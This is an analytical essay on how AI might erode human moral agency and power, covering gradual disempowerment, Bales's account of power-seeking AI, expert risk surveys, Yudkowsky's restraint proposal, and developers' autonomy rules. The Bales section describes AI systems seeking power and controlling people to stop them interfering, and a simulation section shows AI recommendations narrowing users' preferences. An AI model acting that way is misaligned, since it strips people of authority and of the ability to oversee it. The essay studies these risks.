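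The other assumption is that most people will rely on AI too much. Chan says Danaher has shown only that they will be tempted. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an "experience machine" that could give people any experiences they liked for the rest of their lives. Many readers say they would not plug in, because they want to live their own lives and be a certain kind of person. Chan expects many people to refuse, for the same reasons, to let AI run their lives. Chan accepts that some would give in despite their intentions, but thinks Danaher needs to show that most would.

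AI assistants take over one task at a time, so the experience machine, where a person gives up everything in a single decision, is a poor guide to how people might become morally passive. Suppose a man makes 100 decisions a month that affect other people, and each year he hands over a tenth of those he still makes. After ten years he makes about 35 a month, and after twenty about 12, though no single step felt like plugging into the machine. This may exaggerate his loss, because if he hands over the dull decisions first, the last 12 could be the ones that matter most.

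Chan is right that nobody has shown most people would go this far. In the die-roll experiments, most participants said they would rather do the task themselves in future. Severe dependence on Claude was also rare. But the freedom to refuse helps only in private life, and Chan does not challenge the claim about government. A woman who never uses an AI assistant could still lose her benefits because of a finding that Ruth approved without checking.

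### Time freed from work

A more hopeful reply is that machines free people for more important things. Danaher calls this the "age-old response" and partly accepts it, since many jobs are miserable and having to earn a living also restricts people's agency. William Wilberforce inherited enough money to spend decades campaigning against the slave trade, and many charities today depend on retired volunteers. If machines gave everyone that much free time, far more people could take up a cause.

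These examples show what free time makes possible, but not what most people would do with it. Other rich men of Wilberforce's day gambled their fortunes away. Danaher adds that the reply works only if machines leave some of the more important activities to people. Wilberforce's free time did good because he and his allies could persuade Parliament to change the law. Someone with as much time and conviction would achieve little if governments no longer had any reason to listen.

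### How institutions could stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen without anyone planning it. They think economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these systems have always needed people to run them. That need is easy to overlook because no one has ever seen a society without it.

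In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. Companies produce what ordinary people want because those people have money to spend, and most of them have it because someone needs their work. If AI did that work instead, much of the money would go elsewhere, and companies would have less reason to produce what ordinary people want.

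Culture has depended on people because ideas could spread only through human minds. Harmful ideas could spread, but those that ruined a community tended to disappear with it. AI systems can create and pass on ideas themselves, so an idea might succeed because it suits machines. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People wrote about Sydney online, their writing ended up in the training data of later models, and a few lines of text could then make other companies' models behave like Sydney. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could reproduce it easily.

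Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that states' need for taxpayers, soldiers and officials encouraged governments to educate their people and extend political rights. They compare a future state that lived on AI profits to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can give less attention to their citizens. Even a dictator needs police who will obey, and human police sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. Replacing them with obedient machines would remove that protection, just as it would if machines replaced the clerk who refuses a dishonest order.

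This outcome could come about even if no one wanted it and every machine did exactly what its owner asked. If a neighbouring agency replaced its officials with a program and handled claims at a tenth of the cost, Ruth's managers would find it hard to justify keeping her. A company that kept human managers could lose customers to faster rivals, and a country that kept human military planners might fear defeat. Students would stop training for jobs they expected to disappear, which would make replacing people even more attractive.

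Remedies can also make people more dependent. The state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but it would then control its citizens' livelihoods just when it no longer needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues think no one yet has a plausible plan for preventing this gradual loss of human power.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people may become richer while their share of economic power shrinks. Suppose the economy produces 100 units and people's spending directs 70 of them. Later it produces 1,000 and people direct 140. They can buy twice as much, but their choices now shape 14% of the economy instead of 70%. In "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to get even basic necessities, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Rising incomes would not prove that people were safe. In a simplified model the researchers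 present, wages grow at first and then collapse before machines can do every job.

Danaher predicts that people will stop exercising their moral agency, whereas Kulveit and colleagues mainly predict that it will stop having an effect. Citizens could study every issue and vote carefully without affecting the outcome. They would also gradually lose their actual authority, because even if they formally kept the final say, it might be over decisions that no human could follow. Kulveit and colleagues fear for people's capacity for moral judgment only in their more extreme scenarios, such as one in which AI-made entertainment and propaganda can reliably override it.

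### Whether institutions help only those they need

Institutions sometimes help people they do not need. Buchanan and Powell gave the example that many countries spend large sums on people with severe disabilities. Norway has earned a great deal from oil for decades and is still a democracy, though it was already one when it found the oil. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that voters and taxpayers chose these policies when they had power of their own. No one knows whether the policies would continue if people lost that power. Norway's example still suggests that strong institutions can survive a new source of wealth if they are in place before it arrives. Countries should therefore strengthen their institutions while they still depend on their citizens.

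If machines did the important work, people would lose influence that they now hold mostly as a group. In a country with 50 million voters, one vote almost never decides an election, but together the voters can dismiss a government. The world as a whole still depends on what humans do, even though no one is in charge of it.

A citizen in a democracy keeps her vote when her neighbour has better judgment, and it is not obvious why she should lose it when a machine's judgment is better. Some might still accept the loss if machines governed better. The argument for letting her decide is stronger for decisions about her own life than for those that affect others, since better government could save the lives of people who never agreed to be governed badly.

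### Machines that seek power

Bales sets this gradual process aside and asks what would happen if AI systems actively sought power and got it. He distinguishes power to do things from power over other people. A researcher who cures cancer gains wealth and can do more with her life, and so can her patients. So AI systems could become very powerful without taking any power from humans. But they might use up resources people need or take control of people to stop them from interfering.

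He describes three results. Under domination, people would lose authority. Under incapacitation, they would lose their effect on their own daily lives, and under disenfranchisement, they would lose both their effect on the direction of civilisation and their authority over it. People could still be able to tell right from wrong in all three cases.

Bales does not predict that all this will happen. He lists ten claims that bear on the most radical outcomes, including that some AI systems will have goals of enormous scope and that people will fail to control those goals. Those outcomes would not require all ten to be true, but he considers the existing arguments for the claims speculative. He adds that a machine might do better by trading with people than by using force, since people could fight back with AI systems of their own.

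These doubts do less damage to Kulveit and colleagues' argument, which doesn't require machines to have ambitions. Bales himself mentions that many systems with modest goals might together disenfranchise humanity without aiming to, and he compares their many small demands on resources to locusts stripping a field. But the gradual argument also rests on an uncertain assumption, that machines will replace people in almost every role. If people stayed indispensable in even a few important roles, companies and governments would still have to bargain with them.

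Bales's distinctions also help explain why relative disempowerment could be hard to notice, since people would be disenfranchised without being incapacitated. They could have comfortable homes, good friends and plenty of private moral decisions to make while losing their influence over almost everything else. In his most extreme example, humans keep most of the Earth's resources and AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. How much people would have lost in that case is debatable, because they have never had any influence over other stars.

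### How experts rate the risk

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks from AI over the five years to 2030. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. One risk was "loss of human agency and autonomy", and 127 of the experts said they had expertise in it.

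For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy. Loss of agency was not among the top five risks by expected severity or by how often experts named it a top concern. The experts gave it a 5 to 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, assuming companies and governments took practical and affordable precautions. The figure for the concentration of power in a few hands was 11%.

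These probabilities are high for a five-year period, but they may be exaggerated. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes a higher probability than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. The figures may also understate the risk, because a gradual process can take longer than five years. The researchers warn, too, that slow social changes may be harder to imagine as catastrophes than attacks are.

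The survey's definition also combines different kinds of loss. It covers people who delegate important decisions to AI (roughly, a loss of exercise), people who can no longer shape a fulfilling life (roughly, a loss of effect) and people who become "cognitively enfeebled" (roughly, a loss of capacity). The experts' comments suggest they had different dangers in mind. One put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% without new precautions and 5% with them, partly because of gradual disempowerment. Another worried about suicides among people who turn to AI for emotional support. A third thought people would neglect the problem over the next five years, which might be their only chance to prevent the worst outcomes.

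None of the ratings directly measures the passivity that Danaher fears. The survey's scale covered ten kinds of harm, including injury, financial loss and damage to rights or democratic norms, but had no category for people who stop making moral decisions. An expert who expected everyone to become like the passengers in *Wall-E* might have had to rate the harm as negligible, because none of those passengers is poor or oppressed.

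## Help that leaves people in charge of their own lives

The passengers in *Wall-E* have nothing to decide because the robots look after them too well. A benevolent superintelligence could do the same to everyone unless it held back some of its help. Yudkowsky's *Free to Optimize* (2009) describes two ways powerful help can go wrong. It can ensure that a person gets the result she wanted whatever she does, or it can seem so reliable that she stops trying.

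The first problem is that people's efforts stop affecting outcomes, and the second is that people stop making those efforts. Either can happen without the other. If a machine secretly guaranteed a student's exam results, she might study as hard as ever without affecting them. Another student might stop studying and fail because she wrongly believed that a machine had guaranteed her results.

Human helpers rarely cause the first problem, because they can't predict or control enough of someone's life, but they do cause the second. Yudkowsky gives the example of children with hundred-million-dollar trust funds, who could do many things but have little reason to, though some turn out fine. A superintelligence could pretend it would not help, so that people kept trying. Yudkowsky rejects this because people want to steer their own lives, not merely to believe they do.

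### The million-dollar example

Suppose an AI wants Maya to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that she will earn $999,750 by herself, so it gives her $250 and leaves. If it had predicted that she would earn nothing, it would have given her the whole million, so it was prepared to interfere far more than the $250 gift suggests. The table compares this policy with two fixed gifts.

| What Maya earns | Final wealth if the AI tops her up to $1,000,000 | Final wealth with a flat gift of $1,000,000 | Final wealth with a flat gift of $250 |
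|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $250 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 | $500,250 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 |

Under the top-up policy, each dollar Maya earns reduces the AI's gift by a dollar, so her work makes no difference to her final wealth. With either flat gift, each dollar she earns adds a dollar to her final wealth. The $1,000,000 gift is 4,000 times as large as the $250 top-up, but with it her final wealth depends much more on her own effort.

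A large flat gift does little about the second danger, since a trust fund is also a flat gift. If Maya started with $250, earning $999,750 would multiply her wealth by 4,000, but if she started with $1,000,000, it would only roughly double her wealth. She might well decide not to bother, but that would at least be a real choice, because she would end up with about half as much money as if she had earned it.

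### Whether the AI's reasoning matters

In the bottom row of the table, the AI gives Maya $250 under both the top-up and the flat gift, and she ends up with $1,000,000. Yudkowsky imagines an argument about whether the difference between the two matters. One side counts only what the AI did. It gave Maya $250 and left, so she would have had only $250 if she had then stopped working. The other side replies that the AI settled the outcome before she started, because if it had foreseen that she would stop working, it would have given her the million.

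The reply draws on Newcomb's problem, in which you can take a closed box alone or also take an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it expected you to take that box alone. People who do so reason as if their choice determines what the predictor has already done, because its prediction matches their choice. In the same way, Maya's decision to work can be said to determine the size of the AI's gift.

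The first side finds this alarming because it makes the value of Maya's success depend on the AI's private reasoning. Even a gift of $1,000,000 would take away her control if the AI chose that amount to make her finish with exactly $1,999,750. The second side accepts this, arguing that people don't care who cures cancer as long as someone does, but may care a great deal whether they earned their own success.

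A reader's comment on the essay suggests a simpler test, asking what the AI would have done if Maya had worked more or less. This would satisfy the second side without referring to the AI's thoughts. Nobody can observe what would have happened to Maya, but people could compare many cases. If the idle and the hard-working all ended up with exactly $1,000,000, the AI would clearly be topping them up. The AI could also announce its policy in advance and keep to it, so both sides would agree about how much depended on Maya.

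Another reader objected that even under the top-up policy, whether Maya earned her fortune or was idle still depends on her. That may be enough if she loves her work. It is less satisfying in moral cases. Someone who feeds a hungry neighbour wants the neighbour to eat, and may find the act hollow if a machine would have fed him anyway.

### Stable rules instead of a helper

Yudkowsky models his remedy on the way courts follow precedent. A judge might sometimes reach a better decision by ignoring precedent, but people could then no longer predict the law and plan around it. He suggests that a superintelligence could likewise give people a world with better rules and otherwise leave them alone. The rules would have to be stable and simple enough for people to use them for their own purposes, as engineers use the law of gravity. People don't pray to gravity to spare an aeroplane, because they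 know the law has no exceptions. They would pray to a superintelligence that made exceptions, so Yudkowsky wants a world without "meddling gods". He presents this only as the least harmful way to help that he has thought of.

The rules must be stable, and they must also let people's results vary with their choices. The top-up policy, "Anyone who earns less than $1,000,000 will receive the difference," is stable and simple, but everyone who earns less than that ends up with the same amount. Some readers of the essay compared this to welfare. One preferred fixed payments with known conditions to having an official decide what each claimant deserves, and another suggested an unconditional income, which works like the flat gift.

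The rules may also be hard to keep simple. "No one dies by accident" sounds simple but covers countless situations, and something intelligent would have to apply it. Yudkowsky answered that people need to understand only the rules, not the process that produces them. For example, people can predict judges even though judges' reasoning is complicated. But this is partly because judges think like other people, and a superintelligence may not. Yudkowsky conceded that existing legal systems fail his test, since nobody can know all the regulations.

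One reader wanted "fundamental choices" rather than choices within a scheme the AI had devised. If people could not change the rules, they would still make decisions that mattered, but they would lose authority over the most important ones. Letting them vote on changes would restore that authority but make the rules less stable, a trade-off democracies already accept.

### A murder and a famine

Restraint is easy to defend when it means Maya loses some money, but much harder when it means people die. Suppose a superintelligence knows that Martin will poison his brother David tonight. If it never intervenes in individual cases, David will die, which is a terrible thing to allow just so that one of Martin's choices has its intended effect.

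A general rule might save David. For example, the superintelligence could give every home a device that neutralises common poisons, whoever put them there. Unlike the God Machine, this would leave Martin's mind alone, so he could still decide to kill David, and other people could blame him for trying. But Martin can study a stable rule as easily as anyone else, so he might look for a poison that the device misses, or use a knife.

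A broader rule requiring the superintelligence to stop every murder would close these gaps. But the superintelligence would have to watch everyone and decide which killings were self-defence, and Yudkowsky's proposal was supposed to avoid judgments of that kind. A strict version of the proposal must therefore let some victims die. It would be better to relax the proposal for clear cases of murder, since one announced exception would hardly stop innocent people from planning their lives.

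A famine is easier to handle because relief can follow a formula. Suppose a drought strikes two districts that each need 100,000 tonnes of grain to reach the next harvest. The northern district has stored 40,000 tonnes and the southern district none. If the superintelligence sends each district what it lacks, the north gets 60,000 tonnes and the south 100,000, so the north gains nothing from its foresight. If it sends 100,000 tonnes to any district whose rainfall drops below a published level, nobody starves and the north has 40,000 tonnes left to sell or keep. This uses 40,000 tonnes more relief grain, but it preserves the districts' reason to store their own.

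However, a rule based on rainfall would not help people who are starving because of a war. The superintelligence would have to let them die or make an exception, and an exception seems clearly right here too. Restraint does much less harm when someone's business fails, because she can usually try again.

Anthropic has accepted a similar drawback for its existing models. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, contains a few absolute prohibitions, including one on helping to make biological weapons. These limit what Claude may do without requiring it to stop anyone else. Claude should not undermine appropriate human oversight even to prevent an attack with such weapons. Anthropic admits that this is unattractive in some cases but values the predictability. It also worries that Claude's own values or reasoning may be flawed. That worry would fade if machines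 proved to have excellent judgment, whereas Yudkowsky's reason for restraint applies even to a machine that never makes mistakes.

### When serving people's wishes narrows their lives

The AI in Yudkowsky's example had its own target for Maya. It might seem safer to build an AI that only tries to do what she wants. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that such an AI could still leave her with less control over her life:

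1. The AI chooses whatever it expects people to approve of.
2. What people want depends partly on their surroundings, which include the AI.
3. Simple, predictable wishes are easier to satisfy than complicated ones.
4. So the AI will tend to simplify people's wishes, even if it never lies or seeks power.
5. People may not notice, because they can feel in control when they are not.

Step 4 is the weakest. An AI that tried to win approval over many years would have a reason to change what people want. One that treated each request separately would not, though it could still change what they want as a side effect, as happens in the researchers' simulation.

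In the simulation, a person repeatedly chooses among four options that are equally good in the long run, while random outside influences keep changing how much she values each one. Without an AI, she chose all four about equally often over 10,000 steps. In another version, an AI recommended whichever option it estimated she valued most, and each recommendation slightly raised that option's value to her. This effect was 1/200 as strong as the random influences, but she ended up choosing a single option almost all the time.

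A nudge this small can matter because random influences largely cancel out. In a simplified example, 10,000 random pushes of size 1, up or down, typically add up to about 100 in one direction or the other. If 10,000 nudges of size 1/200 all point the same way, they add up to 50.

The result is less surprising than it sounds, because the researchers assumed that recommendations raise the value of what the AI recommends. They did not measure whether real AI advice does this. But the simulation shows why satisfaction is a poor guide to how much control a person has, since the simulated person received more total reward with the AI than without it and would have had no reason to complain.

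### Preserving agency directly

Mitelut and colleagues conclude that an AI should protect people's agency as a separate aim, alongside doing what people want. The researchers define agency as having valuable goals to choose from in the future, and the means to achieve them. They score each goal by how much it would add to the person's well-being and how achievable it is, then sum the scores to measure the person's agency. When choosing an action, the AI would add a measure of the action's effect on everyone's agency to its estimate of how much people would approve.

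Suppose four careers are open to Maya and each scores 10, for a total of 40. An AI's plan would raise one to 50 and close off the other three. The total would rise to 50, so a simple sum would favour the plan. To prevent this, the researchers multiply the new score of any goal that gets worse by a penalty factor. But a closed career presumably scores 0, and 0 times any penalty is still 0, so the total stays at 50. The AI should instead subtract a penalty for every point lost. If the penalty were one point each, the 30 lost points would reduce the total to 20, and the AI would reject the plan.

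A harder problem is deciding which options matter. A woman who marries or enters a convent chooses to give up many options. If an AI kept them open against her wishes, it would take away her authority in order to protect her agency. Mitelut and colleagues' proposal would make this more likely. They propose that AI systems, not people, should increasingly judge what protects agency, because people will not be able to follow the consequences of a superintelligence's actions.

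Another suggestion is more promising. In a further simulation, there was a hard limit on how far the AI could change the value of an option, and the person continued to choose among several options. Such a limit would restrict the AI's influence instead of the woman's choices. She could still enter the convent, but the AI could not gradually talk her into it.

The calculation would also be enormous, since every action can affect many people's options far into the future. As a practical substitute, the researchers suggest checking proposed actions against agreed rights, such as those in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. This check would catch an AI that took away people's votes, but it probably wouldn't catch one that wrote all their love letters for them.

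A reader of an online summary of *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* objected that people already value having choices, so an AI that learned human values would protect agency. The reply was that agency needs special priority because the AI would otherwise trade it away for other goals, and because human values are flexible. The objection works if people will keep valuing choice, but if the AI's advice can make them value it less, learning what they currently want will not protect their agency.

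### What developers' rules say about autonomy

AI companies have started to write rules about users' autonomy for their existing models. Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026, requires Claude to respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives, even decisions that may harm them. For example, if someone plans a legal but very dangerous activity, Claude may express concern but should accept that the decision is theirs.

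In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic allows users to rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but Claude should respond differently to someone who wants to improve. Anthropic also asks Claude to encourage independent thinking and to be wary of promoting its own views, because it talks to so many people that small nudges could affect a whole society, a danger close to the one in the simulation.

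OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec* (2025), aimed to maximise users' autonomy as far as was safe and feasible. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explained that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously. If the models obeyed only instructions they thought good for society, OpenAI would be deciding moral questions for everyone. The company also wants people to be able to predict its models' default behaviour, which resembles Yudkowsky's case for stable rules.

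OpenAI revised its AI model guidelines on 29 October 2026 and made human agency one of their five main values. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, models should help users make their own decisions and pursue their own goals. A model comparing job offers may assume that a user still wants predictable hours because she said so earlier. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the model must show her this assumption and let her correct it.

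Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives another example, in which a user has asked ChatGPT to stop him from ordering sweets on impulse. If he then asks for a chocolate cake, the model should ask whether he means it, and order it if he says yes. It should never treat its prediction of what he wants as his decision. The top-up AI made a similar mistake when it acted on a forecast of Maya's choices. Asking first also keeps the model far from coherent extrapolated volition, under which a machine could act on wishes people had never expressed.

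The blogger thezvi complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in difficult cases. The sweets example becomes difficult if the user makes an exception every night, because placing the order respects what he wants now but not what he wanted when he asked for help. Neither company has a simple rule for deciding whether to place the order or refuse.

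Both companies admit that their models do not always behave as these documents require. The rules also mostly concern how a model treats the person using it, so they would not stop a welfare office from replacing its officials with a program. Anthropic's constitution goes somewhat further by asking Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. That would restore some of the protection people lose when obedient machines replace soldiers and police, but only against illegitimate uses of power, and a government can legally replace its officials with programs. Users also have no vote on the rules. OpenAI invites comments on its document but decides what it says, and published new versions in August and October 2026.

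## Abundance, progress and human flourishing

Rules like these limit what people might lose when machines do more for them. Optimists put more weight on what people would gain, and they expect the gains to be moral as well as material. They make three independent arguments. The first is that abundance would remove the scarcity behind much wrongdoing. The second is that past progress widened people's moral concern and gave them more power to act on it, so further progress should do the same. The third is that better health, more free time and more knowledge would let far more people live well.

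In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, imagines millions of copies of an AI system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He thinks they could help defeat most diseases within 5 to 10 years. His "dream scenario" for poor countries is economic growth of 20% a year. Sub-Saharan Africa produces about $2,000 per person, so ten years of such growth would raise this to about $12,000, close to China's present level, if the population stayed the same. Amodei stresses that this will not happen by default.

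### Does scarcity cause wrongdoing?

Some people steal because they are poor, and some countries fight over land or oil. If machines made the necessities of life almost free, people would have less reason to do either.

Alaska offers a partial test, because the state pays nearly every resident a yearly share of its oil income. In *Universal Cash and Crime* (2020), Watson, Guettabi and Reimer compared police reports before and after the payments. Property crime fell by 8% in the following four weeks, violent crime did not change, and incidents involving drink or drugs rose by 10%. A yearly cheque is far from abundance, but the pattern makes sense, because money removes a reason to steal and does much less about jealousy or humiliation. Martin, who planned to poison his brother over their mother's will, may have minded the insult more than the lost inheritance.

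In a Dutch experiment, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop delivered envelopes addressed to someone else to rich and poor households, and some of the envelopes visibly contained cash. Rich households returned more of them. But after accounting for financial pressure and the greater value of money to poor families, the researchers found no difference in how much the two groups cared about others. On this evidence, ending poverty would make people behave better without making them care more about others.

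Other researchers think wealth makes people worse. *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior* (Piff and colleagues, 2012) reported that at a busy crossroads in California, drivers of the most expensive-looking cars cut off other vehicles about 30% of the time, compared with less than 10% for the cheapest. An earlier paper by the same group reported that poorer people were more generous in a laboratory game. These studies were small, and larger ones mostly don't support their findings. *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class on Prosocial Behavior* (Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle, 2015) used large representative surveys and found that people of higher social class were more likely to give to charity and to volunteer. Two preregistered attempts to replicate the generosity result also failed. Wealth probably has little effect on character in either direction.

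None of these studies shows what would happen if everyone became rich at once. Some goods would stay scarce because people want them only to have more than others. In Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom gives the example of a billionaire with a 200-metre yacht who has to build a longer one after another billionaire builds one of 210 metres. No amount of economic growth can give both of them the longest yacht. People also commit serious wrongs for status and power, which are scarce in the same way.

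*Reducing Crime and Violence* (Blattman, Jamison and Sheridan, 2017) reports an experiment with 999 men in Monrovia, Liberia, many of whom lived by theft or drug dealing. Some received $200, some eight weeks of therapy aimed at self-control and a new self-image, and some both. Either treatment alone reduced crime for a while, but only the combination still had a large effect a year later. Abundance may therefore complement moral education by helping people who already want to live differently, but it may be a poor substitute for that education.

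Amodei does not expect abundance to bring peace by itself. He sees no strong reason to think AI will promote peace and democracy as he expects it to improve health, because it can help both sides in a conflict. It could also make propaganda and surveillance much more effective.

### Does progress widen moral concern?

The argument from progress is the more ambitious claim that people's values will improve. Amodei thinks a few simple intuitions have far-reaching implications. Almost everyone agrees that children should not die of preventable diseases. It is then easy to conclude that this applies to everyone's children, and then that people should work together to prevent these deaths. He believes this kind of reasoning was already moving humanity towards democracy and the rule of law, and that AI could speed this up.

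The economist Benjamin Friedman argues in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005) that people judge how well they are doing by comparing themselves with their own past and with other people. When most people's incomes are rising, they feel they are getting ahead, so they mind less if immigrants or minorities get ahead too. When incomes stagnate, they become more protective of their rank. Friedman finds this pattern in American and European history, though he admits that the Great Depression is an important exception, because in the United States it led to the New Deal rather than to less generous politics.

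American opinion fits the broad trend better than it fits Friedman's mechanism. According to Gallup, 4% of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people in 1958, and 94% did in 2021. Income per person more than tripled in that time. But approval also rose from 29% in 1972 to 48% in 1991, when the typical man's wages hardly grew. Television, schooling and the civil rights movement presumably contributed. If Friedman is right, his mechanism also raises a problem for anyone who imagines a perfected world, because it depends on living standards that keep rising. He gives no reason to expect tolerance from people who are very rich and no longer getting richer.

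The political scientist Christian Welzel argues that the level of resources matters more. *Freedom Rising* (2013) uses surveys from 95 societies to measure "emancipative values", such as support for sexual equality, for personal choice about matters like divorce, and for giving people a say in decisions. These values are much stronger in societies where people have more education, wealth and access to information. Welzel thinks this is because freedom becomes more valuable to people once they have the means to use it. For example, a farmer who needs all her children to work the land has little reason to value their freedom to choose a career.

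Critics such as Alemán and Woods doubt that the survey questions mean the same thing in every country. Tolerance also differs from generosity, since someone can approve of her neighbour's divorce and still ignore a famine. And prosperity has increased people's power to do harm. World meat production has grown about fivefold since 1961, largely because more people can afford meat, and much of it now comes from animals raised in crowded sheds. Anyone who thinks those animals matter morally has to count this as a very large failure of moral progress.

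### Prosperity without workers

Even if prosperity improved people's values in the past, AI could bring a different kind of prosperity. In nearly every society that Friedman and Welzel study, people became richer because their work became more productive. Prosperity and the need for people's work rose together, so it is hard to tell from history which produced the moral gains. If AI did the work, prosperity would keep rising while the need for people's work fell.

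Countries that live on oil are the nearest thing to a test of whether wealth alone fosters democracy and emancipative values. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Michael Ross (2001) found that oil wealth went with less democratic government across 113 states, but Haber and Menaldo (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found no sign that oil made them more authoritarian. The Gulf monarchies have much weaker emancipative values than one would expect from their incomes. This suggests that wealth alone is not enough, although they also differ from countries such as Sweden in many other ways.

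Amodei accepts much of this worry, which is also the core of the gradual disempowerment argument. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he writes that the implicit bargain behind democracy might stop working if the economy no longer needed the population as a whole. He suggests higher taxes on the rich and more philanthropy, but describes his proposals for dealing with job losses as ways to buy time.

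Amodei's later statements are about who should decide. In November 2026 Axios reported that some people at Anthropic thought sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over decisions that humans now make. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), Amodei rejected the idea that people should give up their free will to AI, and wrote that society should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". Sam Altman of OpenAI has called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea". Both men want people to keep their authority, but good intentions at two companies would be a weak replacement for the economic leverage people have now.

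### Does free money make people passive?

If machines took most jobs, people would need another income, and Danaher fears that living on state payments would make them more passive. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest American experiment with regular, unconditional payments. For three years, 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois received $1,000 a month, while a comparison group of 2,000 received $50. Those who got the larger sum worked about 1.3 hours less a week than the comparison group, and the share with jobs or looking for them was two percentage points lower. They spent most of the extra time on leisure. They also gave about $22 a month more to other people, according to the organisation that ran the trial.

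Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023) studied villagers in Kenya who received about 75 US cents a day, some of whom were due to receive it for twelve years. After two years, the villagers worked as much in total as before, but more of them worked for themselves. In a German trial, just over 100 people received €1,200 a month for three years, and their working hours showed no clear reduction.

These results count against the idea that people become idle as soon as they have some security, but they are much weaker evidence about a world without jobs. The American and German payments were temporary, so giving up a career would have been foolish, and recipients' friends and neighbours still went to work. Working a little less is also a poor measure of moral passivity, because a woman who uses her free hour to visit her father may be exercising her agency more than before.

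Ruxandra Teslo (2026), who writes about biology and medicine, thinks the optimists misunderstand what people fear. *Curing cancer won't redeem AI* cites a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in which 64% worried about losing jobs to AI. Teslo argues that work gives people status and a sense of control as well as an income, and points to a poll in which Americans strongly preferred new jobs to direct payments. She thinks curing disease would not be worth permanently devaluing most people's existence.

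The people polled live where a job is the main source of respect, and their grandchildren might feel differently. Teslo also treats health as separate from agency, but illness and early death destroy agency more completely than unemployment does. In 1990 about 9% of the world's children died before age five, and by 2023 fewer than 4% did. Most of the children saved by that change will grow up to be moral agents. Teslo is right, though, that a cure for cancer doesn't give a healthy man of forty anything to do, which is the problem Bostrom takes up.

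### Deep Utopia

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines a "solved world" in which people have built superintelligence safely and share its benefits fairly. In this post-instrumental condition, nobody needs their effort, and they can change their own bodies and minds almost as they please. He asks what would then give their lives a point.

Hammerton (2024) explains in a review of *Deep Utopia* that one of the two problems Bostrom separates is "shallow redundancy", the loss of paid work because machines do every job better and more cheaply. Bostrom considers this problem fairly superficial, since schools could prepare children for leisure instead of employment, and people could fill their lives with friendship, sport, art and conversation, as some aristocrats did.

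"Deep redundancy" goes further and makes the hobbies pointless too. A retired man might go running to stay fit, but tiny robots could condition his muscles while he slept. He might study Italian, but a machine could edit his brain so that he woke up speaking it. Robots might even bring up children better than their parents could. Bostrom compares practical necessity to an insect's hard outer skeleton, which holds its soft parts in shape. People have always had to earn a living and look after their bodies, and nobody knows what shape a life would take without such demands.

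His answer has several layers, starting with intense pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too quickly. The inhabitants could combine it with the appreciation of beauty, truth and goodness. They could also have what he calls artificial purpose, by setting themselves goals that limit the means they can use. A golfer, for example, wants to get the ball into the hole using only a club, so carrying it there by hand would not help. Amodei likewise points out that most people are not the best in the world at anything and hardly mind. He enjoys trying to cycle up a mountain faster, although other people are much better at it.

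Danaher reaches a similar conclusion in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He thinks that many jobs are bad for people and that people should welcome the end of work, but he worries about what automation does to the rest of life. His preferred remedy is a "virtual utopia", in which people devote themselves to games and other activities whose stakes they invent. He borrows from the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Players can develop skill, courage and fairness, and can treat one another well or badly.

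Some people will still want purposes they did not make up. Bostrom replies that other people can supply them. Suppose Maya's brother asks her to speak at his wedding. An AI could write a better speech, but he wants hers, and if she cares about what he wants, she has to write it herself. Traditions work the same way, since a family that sent robots to perform its rituals would not have kept those rituals up. Bostrom thinks many such "quiet values" already exist, and that people overlook them because suffering and injustice are more urgent.

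Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* calls one of Bostrom's schemes gimmicky, in which one person arranges to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climber has someone to save. The review also doubts that sport would survive, because a weightlifting contest would hold little interest if a computer could predict exactly how much each person would lift after a year of ideal training. It prefers an idea that Bostrom mentions only briefly, of zones where the machines would not rescue anyone, so that a climber who fell into a crevasse might die. People would have to decide whether a climber could change her mind halfway down, a serious moral and political question with no technical answer.

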